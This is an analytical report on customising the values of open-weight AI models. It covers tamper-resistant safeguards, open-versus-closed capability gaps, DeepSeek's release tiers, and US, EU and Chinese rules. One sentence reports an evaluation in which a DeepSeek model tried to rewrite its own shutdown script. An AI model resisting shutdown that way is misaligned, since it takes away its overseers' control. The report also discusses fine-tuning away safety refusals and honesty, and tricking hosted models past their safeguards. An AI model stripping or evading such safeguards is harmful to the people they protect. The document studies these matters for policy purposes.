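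Examples about prayer or Sunday Mass would presumably be safe. Examples about assisted death, suicide or abuse are riskier, because a developer's set of harmful examples would probably cover the same subjects. A safeguard can also react to subjects that its developer didn't include. Wang and colleagues built one version of SEAM from seven categories of harmful content and then fine-tuned the model on seven others. In the most intensive run, the model's general ability score fell from 50.9 to 26.6. But all of that material was harmful, so the experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning on an unpopular moral view would have the same effect.

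A few borderline examples probably wouldn't ruin the model. When Wang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into an ordinary dataset, general ability hardly changed even when they made up 20% of the mixture. But Tamirisa and colleagues warn that people who fine-tune a TAR-protected model for good purposes must keep the restricted subject out of their data, or the model may perform poorly. If that subject were biosecurity, Catholic writing on gene editing or vaccine research might hurt the model's performance.

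The diocese should therefore try a few hundred examples first and check the model's general ability before and after. It should also train a LoRA adapter instead of changing the weights directly. If the model collapses, the diocese can delete the adapter and still have the original.

Political refusals are a harder case because the developer's safeguard and the customizer's aim may conflict directly. If DeepSeek had protected R1's political refusals with a mature version of TAR or SEAM, Perplexity might have failed to remove them or ended up with a damaged model. This could happen even if the developer didn't intend it. Frank found nearly the same internal signal for political subjects and safety refusals in one model, and in a model like that, a safeguard for the safety refusals could easily protect the political ones too.

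Some safeguards block all retraining. To show how training speed can be controlled, Rosati and colleagues built SpecDef, which changes a model's weights so that the model gives almost the same answers as before but breaks down when someone fine-tunes it in the usual way. It worked on a 20-billion-parameter model, including against LoRA. The researchers acknowledge that SpecDef prevents training on every kind of data. A diocese that fine-tuned a protected model on the Catechism would therefore get the same broken model as someone who used harmful material. The researchers hope later versions will block only chosen kinds of data.

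### Could a developer lock in its own outlook?

The mathematics of TAR and PATCHER does not restrict them to weapons or crime. A developer could replace the safe answers with its preferred answers about Taiwan, and the harmful examples with answers that contradict them. The training would then be designed to preserve the developer's position, as it is now designed to preserve refusals. None of these papers describes an attempt to do this, so we can only infer whether it would work.

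At present, these safeguards would probably work badly against changes of values. The diocese's planned 40,000 examples would take 1,250 steps at 32 examples per step, which is more than most of the safeguards have withstood in outside tests. A developer would also have to predict what its opponents' training data would look like, because PATCHER protected less well against harmful examples from unfamiliar sources. The developer might manage this for a single question with two obvious sides, but would have much more trouble with a whole moral outlook, which Catholics, Marxists and utilitarians would each try to change in a different direction. Few companies would accept the loss of ability that TAR has caused just to protect their model's opinions.

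Filtering training data is even less suitable for blocking changes of values. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as following a particular set of principles. They offer this as speculation, but it fits earlier experiments in which removing toxic text from the training data sometimes made models easier to push into bad behaviour.

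Relearning religious material would also be much easier than relearning dangerous subjects. O'Brien and colleagues used a set of questions and texts about dangerous subjects in their tests that cost more than $200,000 to make, while anyone can get the Catechism. A developer that removed all religious writing could still do some harm, because 40,000 examples wouldn't replace everything a model normally learns about Catholicism from centuries of theology, history and argument.

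However, research is moving towards more selective control. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) examines whether a developer can stop a released model from learning a chosen ability from new data while keeping the model useful for other things. Abilities are different from values, but the developer, not the diocese, would choose what to forbid.

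Even if a safeguard blocked all fine-tuning, the diocese would lose only the changes that require it. A page of written guidance should work as well as before, because SpecDef barely changes a model's answers.

### Would better safeguards lead to more open models?

On the hopeful view, a developer could release a stronger model if it could show that retraining wouldn't make the model dangerous. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that developers also have a legal reason to want tamper-resistant safeguards. Under American negligence law, a company must take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and it may be liable if criminals can easily adapt its model. Such a release would be an excellent trade for the diocese, which would give up some knowledge of virology and get a more capable model to customize.

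*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that keeping weights private doesn't solve the problem, because customers can also weaken a closed model's safeguards if the developer sells fine-tuning. Better safeguards would address this weakness in both open and closed models.

The evidence isn't yet strong enough for a developer to rely on safeguards alone when releasing a dangerous model, and O'Brien and colleagues themselves recommend filtering only as one of several protections. Developers also publish little about how their models respond to modification. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer is known to have reported harmful fine-tuning tests done before release.

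If a government required a safeguard, the diocese would want developers to choose filtering. But filtering requires a developer to plan ahead and pretrain the model on different data, while SpecDef took less than 15 seconds to apply to a 20-billion-parameter model. A company in a hurry might prefer SpecDef, which would stop an ordinary diocese from retraining the model but wouldn't stop a skilled attacker. Developers may still avoid SpecDef for commercial reasons, because they want people to be able to run their models on cheap hardware, and simple ways of compressing a SpecDef model also break it.

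## Will the strongest models still be released as open weights?

Developers will probably keep their strongest models to themselves but continue to release open-weight models that are a few months behind the best closed ones. The US government considered a ban on strong open models in 2026 and decided against it. But DeepSeek, a major supplier of open weights, now has a policy that could stop people from downloading its best future models. The diocese would stay a few months behind if such limits rise as models improve, but would fall further behind every year if they stay fixed.

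### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its latest overall comparison, from May 2026, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

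*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) is a newer comparison that uses a different index. It counts the days between each open model's release and that of the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December, the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had been released. If none were released, the gap would reach a year in September 2027.

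These indexes may overstate how capable open models are, because developers can tune a model for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Amazon released its own open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December, and its figures show a similar pattern (Amazon, 2026). The table compares scores on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, with scores on tasks from Amazon's own businesses that the company kept out of Ergo's training.

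| Model | DeepSWE | Amazon's private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 77.9 | 58.6 |
| Ergo (open) | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 71.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 71.2 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed, previous generation) | 69.2 | 55.3 |

Kimi beat both current closed models on DeepSWE but lost to them by more than 20 points on Amazon's tasks. That difference is too large to ignore, even though Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, which makes Claude, and one company's tasks are a narrow sample.

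CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has also found a longer lag than the indexes suggest. It judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about equal overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

Many release rules focus on hacking ability. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Barry, 2026) found that the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

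The best model the diocese can download will therefore probably be two to ten months behind the best closed one. None of these tests measured religious counsel, but a model half a year old would probably be good enough for it.

### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of how it will decide which models to release. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes separate approvals for offering a model on DeepSeek's website and API and for releasing its weights, so DeepSeek can offer a model without releasing its weights.

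The filters on DeepSeek's servers don't come with the download, so the company will leave them off when it tests every model it might release. A week earlier, an outside evaluation by Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them.

DeepSeek will assess the risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. These are nearly the same as the four risks in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and match the list in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. For each risk, DeepSeek will compare the new model with the best open and closed models available at the time and assign it to one of three tiers. The table is based on Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* and ChinaTechNews.

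| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek must do before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analyse how close the model comes to a red line, reduce the risks, consider a phased release, and get approval from an ethics committee |
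| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Document a sufficient safety margin below the red line, and get the committee's approval |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek won't accept. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after the company has taken precautions.

Suppose DeepSeek builds a model that is unusually good at biology but weaker in other areas. The scores below are invented because DeepSeek relies on expert judgment and has set no numerical limits.

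| Risk area | New model | Best open model | Best closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 40 | 50 | 70 | L1 |
| Chemical and biological harm | 72 | 45 | 70 | L3 |
| Harmful manipulation | 30 | 40 | 55 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 35 | 45 | 60 | L1 |

The new model's average score is slightly lower than the best open model's, but its biology score alone puts the weights under the strictest condition. DeepSeek could still offer the model on its website if the model passed that approval. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) adds that when the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability. A version with less knowledge of biology would still suit the diocese.

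### Why the limit can move

The same model could become easier to release without anyone changing it. If a rival launched a closed model that scored 85 in biology, DeepSeek's model would drop to L2. If another company then released the weights of a model that scored 75, DeepSeek's would drop to L1 and need only the ordinary assessment.

This rule has a sensible basis, because a weaker model adds little danger when criminals can already download a stronger one. But it also means the least cautious developer can loosen the rule for DeepSeek. Even if releasing the model that scored 75 was a mistake, the policy would let DeepSeek release every weaker model without a red-line analysis.

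The limit can also tighten. A model that scored 65 in biology would be L2 under the original table. If the company with the best closed model withdrew it, and the next best scored 60, the same model would become L3.

A slowdown among closed developers would have a similar effect. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November to January for safety reasons, and that OpenAI has paused some internal training. If DeepSeek keeps improving its models in the meantime, they are more likely to catch up with the closed ones and reach L3.

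For now, the L3 rule probably blocks very little. The strongest open model at hacking is more than six months behind the closed frontier, so a DeepSeek model at the same level would be L2 for hacking. The rule would start to matter if DeepSeek caught up with the closed frontier. In effect, the policy lets open models follow closely behind closed ones but makes it hard to release open models that match them.

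It is too early to know how strictly DeepSeek will apply the policy. The company has promised to state in each future model card which risks it evaluated and why it published the model, and to keep its safety evaluators independent of the teams that manage releases. But it hasn't committed to publishing the full analysis behind a safety margin, and 刘 doubts that companies will always keep voluntary promises that conflict with their commercial interests. DeepSeek has a short record of this kind of testing. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported in December 2025 that the company appeared to have released V3.2 without testing its safety first.

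### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Testing a model without filters shows how it behaves as released, but downloaders can also retrain it. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore fine-tuned the larger version to be as dangerous as possible, using RL with web browsing for biology and practice on hacking challenges for cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level, and was at most slightly better at biology than other open models. OpenAI used these results in its decision to release the weights.

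OpenAI's method, which fine-tunes a model before testing it, is a much better test for an open release than one that leaves the weights unchanged. It is also harder to pass, and the difference will grow as fine-tuning gets cheaper and more effective. A developer that tested only the original weights might release a model that would have failed OpenAI's test.

### Which models companies keep closed

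A company can quickly change its mind about releasing open weights. Meta had been the main American supplier through its Llama models, but in April 2026 it launched Muse Spark only as a hosted service. Epoch AI scored Muse Spark at 155.1 and Kimi K2.6, a leading open model released the same month, at 151.6. An American diocese that had planned to build on Meta's next model would have had to choose a different one.

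Six months later, Meta released the weights of a newer version. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active for each token, that can run on Apple's most powerful desktop computers. It came with software for supervised fine-tuning and RL, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), so Meta clearly expected people to retrain it.

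*Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training and checked it against the company's internal risk thresholds. Meta also kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) attributes that choice to concerns about security and performance.

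Alibaba also withholds the weights of some larger models while continuing to release those of smaller ones. Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API. On 4 December 2026, Alibaba released the weights of a Qwen4 model with 35 billion parameters, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The diocese could afford to run a model of that size, so it would lose less from Alibaba's withholding of larger models than an organization that needs the best available coding agent.

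Other companies have become more open. By 1 December, Amazon was listing Inkling 2 Small among the open-weight models in its comparison, so Thinking Machines Lab seems to have kept its promise to release the weights. Amazon released Ergo, which Raschka ranks as the strongest American open model, at 177 days behind the closed frontier. Amazon says customers asked for open weights so they could run a model on their own hardware and customize it with their own data.

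These releases suggest that commercial interest will keep open weights available even if some developers stop releasing them. Companies that make their money from cloud computing or advertising can benefit when good models are cheap, but a company that makes its money by selling access to its best model has much less reason to give it away.

### Licences

A developer can also publish the weights but limit what people may legally do with them. Epoch AI classifies most of the major open releases it lists as unrestricted, including DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and gpt-oss. DeepSeek mainly uses the MIT licence, which allows nearly anything, and ChinaTechNews expects it to keep doing so.

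Some licence restrictions wouldn't affect a diocese, such as Kimi K2 Thinking's requirement that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. A restriction based on location could be a serious problem. Meta's licence for Llama 4 excluded people and companies based in the European Union, so a diocese in Poland couldn't use the model directly, though one in Texas could. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) notes that Ergo's licence also involves trade-offs. The diocese should read the licence before it pays for training, since a ban on publishing modified versions would stop it from giving its model to parishes.

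### What the United States requires

The American government has so far asked less of open models than of closed ones. After an executive order in June 2026, it set up a voluntary framework in August to review certain closed frontier models for cyber risk. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the framework doesn't yet cover open-source models. The government hasn't published the text, so outsiders can't check whether this exemption applies to every open model or only to American ones.

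An unpublished exemption is a weak basis for a long project because officials could change it without public debate. The framework is voluntary, which offers some reassurance, but a company that depends on government contracts may feel it has little choice but to take part.

The government can also test an open model after its release. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July. If the testers had found something alarming, they could not have recalled the copies downloaded in those three weeks.

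### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers but doesn't ban open weights. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce any risks found, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. Developers of free and open-source models are normally exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but not if the model poses systemic risk.

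Until recently, many leading open models fell below the line. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 took $4.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations and Kimi K2.5 took $5.8 \times 10^{24}$, compared with $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ for GPT-5. Kimi K3 is probably above it. With 104 billion active parameters, the model would reach the threshold after

$$D = \frac{10^{25}}{6 \times 1.04 \times 10^{11}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{13}$$

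or about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained the much smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, and it is unlikely to have used much less for K3.

The duties are hard to meet with open weights. A developer can evaluate a model before releasing it, but it can't watch what people do with private copies or withdraw the model after a serious incident. A cautious company might keep a model closed in Europe, or exclude Europeans from its licence, as Meta did with Llama 4.

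The Act's rules for model developers would be unlikely to apply to the diocese itself. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. For a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations, that threshold is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. The diocese's fine-tuning run would take $6 \times 10^{19}$ operations, about 1/55,000 of the threshold, and even the RL run would use less than a thousandth of it.

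China may add rules of its own. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes signs that Beijing wants stricter rules for more capable models, and draft Chinese export controls could limit releases further. But the foundation also argues that Beijing backs open weights because China has less computing power than the United States, which gives the government a reason to keep allowing most releases.

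### The argument over restrictions

The strongest reason for restricting open weights is that nobody can undo a release. As AISI points out, once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer watch for misuse, repair weak safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. On this view, the lag is useful because it gives defenders several months to prepare before anyone can use the same capabilities without safeguards.

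In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that in tests, GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. A hospital that takes weeks to install an update would be exposed to anyone who could pay that much.

Supporters of open models answer that the same abilities help the people under attack. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. But Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk, points out that a hospital can't change its tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can. He seems right about organizations with small technical teams, which probably include most dioceses.

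Nathan Lambert, who wrote the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, makes a different case against a ban in *6 months to live for open models* (2026). He argues that closed models are less secure than their developers suggest, citing an online group that gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model during a limited private test. People also still trick hosted models into ignoring their safeguards, which is much easier than fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model.

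This weakens the contrast between open and closed models but doesn't remove it. Anthropic could block the group that got into Mythos, which would have been impossible if the group had downloaded the weights.

Lambert's point about enforcement is more persuasive. If the United States banned a Chinese model that remained available in China, criminals could still get it easily. The ban would mostly stop people who obey the law, such as the diocese and the American companies that would host its model. Lambert concludes that only a global agreement could limit how capable open models become, and he doesn't think one is close.

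The policy debate also concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of distilling its models and has taken its case to American legislators. It is partly concerned about safety, since a copied model might gain dangerous abilities without the original's protections. Lambert describes the campaign as regulatory capture, because Anthropic would benefit commercially if the government banned its Chinese competitors' models. He thinks the company should secure its own API instead.

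Anthropic has a commercial motive, and Lambert has an interest too, since he has helped build open models at Ai2. Anthropic's motive doesn't show that its accusations are false. But a ban on Chinese models would be a very broad response to distillation. A dispute about how developers obtained their training data would leave the diocese without most of the strongest models it could customize.

### Lambert's forecast

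On 12 July 2026, Lambert predicted that the US government would probably ban or indefinitely delay any open-weight model meaningfully more capable than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. He expected the issue to become urgent within six months, as open developers reached that level.

There has been no such ban so far, with about five weeks of that period left. Mozilla's technology chief wrote in the September edition of the company's regular survey, *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

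Developers have also released models above Lambert's level since then. On AutomationBench-AA, a test of office-style tasks, Amazon lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 73.3 and Ergo at 70.0, compared with 47.3 for GPT-5.5 and 45.6 for Opus 4.8. These releases are a fair test of the forecast. Lambert was right that open models would soon reach the level that worried officials, but the part about a ban looks wrong.

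He also suggested that the industry could avoid a ban if an American company released a model as capable as the Chinese ones, because politicians would then stop treating open weights as a purely Chinese problem. Meta and Amazon have now released strong models, although Ergo is about three months behind Kimi on Raschka's measure. Their releases came too late to explain the decision Mozilla described in September, but they should make a future ban harder because it would hurt two large American companies as well as Chinese ones.

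A serious attack that used an open model could quickly change this. The government already has a testing centre and a review framework, which it could extend to open models much faster than it could build new ones.

### What cyber and biology limits mean for people who want different values

A limit aimed at one dangerous ability restricts access to the whole model, because a diocese, for example, can't download only the model's skill at counselling families.

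Filtering the pretraining data removes biology abilities fairly well, as O'Brien and colleagues showed, but hacking abilities look harder to remove. Finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing one, and customers pay for those skills. A biology limit might therefore lead a developer to release a filtered model that still suits the diocese, while a cyber limit is more likely to lead it to keep the whole model private.

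Whether the limit is fixed or moving matters even more. If a government had fixed it at the level of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, the best legal open models would be at least a year behind the frontier by April 2027 and at least two years behind by April 2028. DeepSeek's moving limit would let them stay a few months behind indefinitely, as long as closed developers keep improving their models.

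Choosing small models would only delay the effect of a fixed ceiling. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. If that continues, models the diocese can run on one card would reach the ceiling within about a year of the largest models.

Harmful manipulation could affect the diocese more directly than biology or hacking. DeepSeek is concerned about models that use persuasion and deception to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. A model that talks well with grieving people, notices what worries them and gives them good reasons to reconsider a decision might also be good at manipulation. If DeepSeek measured mainly persuasive skill, the best pastoral advisers could be among the models it held back. This is a guess about how the tests might work, but it gives religious groups a reason to care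 how developers design them.

Easy value customization also conflicts with open release. DeepSeek distinguishes a model's ability to deceive people from its inclination to do so, and plans to test both. A model's reluctance to deceive offers real protection while DeepSeek runs it on its own servers, but once the weights are released, someone can train that reluctance away with the same methods the diocese would use to teach Catholic doctrine. The easier a model's values are to change, the less a developer can rely on them when calculating a safety margin.

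A tamper-resistant safeguard that protected only a few traits, such as honesty, could resolve this conflict, but existing safeguards are too weak. Until stronger ones exist, a cautious developer would have to judge an open model mostly by what it can do. The diocese can't improve its chances by promising to use the model well, because everyone else would get the same weights.

If DeepSeek held back an L3 model, the diocese could use it through the API with a written guide, or fine-tune the best model still available for download. The diocese could also prepare for stricter rules by saving the original weights of each strong model when it comes out, since even Kimi K3 would fit on an ordinary external drive.

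## How far does value customization depend on models developed in China?

Value customization depends heavily on Chinese models today, but more out of habit than necessity. Chinese models account for 41% to 70% of recent downloads, derivatives or research use, depending on which of these researchers count. A diocese that needs a model with only about 30 billion parameters could start from an American or Korean one instead. If it wants the strongest model it can download, avoiding Chinese developers would currently put it about three months further behind the frontier.

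### Counting the dependence

People who upload a derivative to Hugging Face usually declare which model they started from, so researchers can trace its origin. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 of the main open language models. Chinese models were the starting point for 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% by February 2026.

Other counts give lower figures. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined which models researchers choose for their papers. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, reports a think tank's study of 1,845 models. Hugging Face (2026) counted downloads from its site, and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* tracked the origins of uploaded models that lack safety training.

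| Measure | Period | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| New derivatives of the main open models | February 2026 | 70% |
| Open-weight choices in papers using one model family | Published August 2026 | 60.5% |
| New models from South Korean accounts | January to August 2026 | 49.3% |
| New uploads of uncensored models and related files | Since spring 2025 | 43–55% |
| Downloads from Hugging Face | Year to spring 2026 | 41% |

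Qwen, Alibaba's model family, makes up most of the Chinese share. It accounts for about 95% of the Chinese-based models in the South Korean study, and for roughly 80% of the Chinese share in both the research papers and the uncensored uploads. Among papers that use one model family, 22% use Qwen and 3% use DeepSeek. Moonshot AI's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM set the standard for what open models can do, but few people had adopted them by the start of 2026, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, it would disrupt far more customizers than if DeepSeek or Moonshot did.

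The raw totals are hard to interpret. Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives in its August report, which Constellation Research quotes, and more than 170,000 in the autumn edition, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that there were over 300,000, perhaps because it included other sites. Many derivatives are only compressed or converted copies, and 85.6% of all models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), a Chinese summary of the August report.

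None of these measures separates changes to a model's values from other changes. The uncensored uploads come closest, and Chinese and Western models are about evenly represented among them. The researchers think people choose Qwen for uncensoring because it is widely used, not because it is Chinese.

### Small models and the largest ones

Customizers of small models have alternatives to Chinese models. In the South Korean study, 14.7% of new models were based on Google's Gemma, 13.8% on Meta's Llama and 9.3% on EXAONE, made by the Korean company LG. Hugging Face counted 82,506 derivatives of Google's models, so a programmer who chose Gemma would find plenty of advice and ready-made tools.

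Qwen probably leads largely because it is convenient to use, as Alibaba publishes models in many sizes while several other Chinese developers now concentrate on large ones. Licences also help. More than 80% of Chinese models with over 20 billion parameters allow commercial use and modification on fairly loose terms, according to 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026).

Suppose the diocese has built its assistant on Qwen3.8-27B and wants to switch to another model. The expense would be annoying but affordable. A LoRA adapter fits only one model, so the diocese would have to train a new adapter, for a few hundred dollars at Tinker's November prices. A new round of human tests would cost nearly $7,000. The diocese could keep its questions and approved answers, though it might have to rewrite the reasoning in the new model's style.

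The largest Chinese open models, however, are usually much bigger than the largest original American ones. In the first seven months of 2026, the biggest Chinese open model released each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, according to 腾讯科技. In five of those months, the biggest original American one had fewer than 130 billion. In the other two, the biggest were NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion, and Thinking Machines' Inkling, with 952 billion. Most American releases above 100 billion parameters were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese models.

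A model released by an American company may be built on Chinese weights. R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1 both started from DeepSeek-R1, and INTELLECT-3 started from a Z.ai base model. A diocese that wants to avoid Chinese weights has to check which base model its model came from.

Two American models, Muse Spark Open and Ergo, have since reduced the gap. On Raschka's measure, Ergo trails Kimi K3.1 Pro by 84 days, which is how far behind someone who avoids Chinese models would now be. The lag would have been much longer in April, before anyone could download either American model.

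### China's draft export rules

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of those that companies cannot export or need a licence to export. The restricted list would include AI models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading capabilities (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*).

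Two provisions make the export controls considerably less restrictive for open weights. The announcement by China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. New open-source releases would qualify for automatic licensing, and the ministry's spokesperson said that companies could in most cases export as soon as they filed, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

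*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports that the ministry also said installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through an API, a website or an app would not. The table applies the draft to several models. Qwen 3.8-Max also exceeds 2 trillion parameters, and its treatment would depend on how Alibaba offered it.

| Model and route | Treatment under the draft |
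|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters), public since July | Outside the controls, because it is already public |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2.8 trillion), public since 4 November | Outside the controls if the catalogue takes effect later, as now seems certain |
| Qwen 3.8-Max through Alibaba's API | Not an export |
| Qwen 3.8-Max with public weights | Outside the controls if already public, otherwise an automatic licence |
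| Qwen 3.8-Max on a foreign customer's own servers, with private weights | A restricted export that needs a licence |
| A future 4-trillion-parameter Kimi with public weights | Automatic licence |

Oddly, the result favors open release. Moonshot would find it easier to release its next very large model publicly than to sell a private copy to one foreign bank. The diocese keeps everything it has already downloaded, and Qwen3.8-27B is far below the size limit.

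Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they export anything on the draft list. They must state the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value of the deal. These requirements fit a licence sale much better than a public download, but DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed the process by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its registration covered models it had recently released and some it expected to release, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026).

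Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro is even better evidence. The model is well above the 2-trillion line, and the company published its weights 19 days after the ministries proposed that line, during a consultation that closed on 15 November. The ministries don't appear to have issued a final version by early December, so the registration rule presumably still applies.

The draft could still hurt open releases later. Officials would receive every filing for an automatic licence and could start refusing some. The draft would also ban exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code. If officials decided that this ban covered a very capable general model, the automatic licence presumably wouldn't exempt it.

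The "world-leading" test is also vague. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the targets as top-ranked models, and a model can lose its rank when a rival overtakes it. The size limit, by contrast, is fixed, although the ministry says it will remove technologies from the list as they become outdated.

### What Beijing seems to want

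The ministry calls the revision routine and says it targets no country. Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), argues that the catalogue stops foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technology. An analyst at a Chinese brokerage tells 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026) that the registrations make it clearer how general-purpose open models can go abroad. The founder of a startup that sells overseas says companies used to guess at the rules and hold back.

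These sources have reasons to sound reassuring. Saillofest (2026), in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l’exportation de ses modèles d’IA*, instead raises the possibility that the draft marks the end of large Chinese open models. This worry has some basis. Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026).

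Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the Chinese government hasn't decided. He notes that Xi Jinping called for openness in a July speech, but also for security and control. Webster also describes incentives that could change the decision. Open models bring Chinese companies attention, investment and perhaps cloud customers, and they undercut expensive American rivals. They also suit developers who are short of chips, because people who run a model themselves don't use the developer's computers.

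He thinks fear of dissent is a less likely reason for a crackdown. The state already monitors the platforms that reach large numbers of Chinese people, and few dissidents could assemble the hardware to run a frontier model unnoticed. A cyberattack on Chinese interests seems a more plausible trigger. Mark Witzke, a scholar of US–China technology policy, similarly told Shen (2026) that Beijing might decide such models are too dangerous to release, especially in open form.

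The evidence so far favours the milder reading, since a government that meant to stop large open releases would be unlikely to promise them automatic licences and then allow the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the list, register and licensing procedure in the draft would let officials stop such releases much more quickly after an attack.

### American pressure on Chinese developers

American policy may slow the supply of Chinese models sooner than Chinese policy does. Chinese developers got around US chip controls by renting American chips in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes that loophole, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. It also adds licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of chip smuggling.

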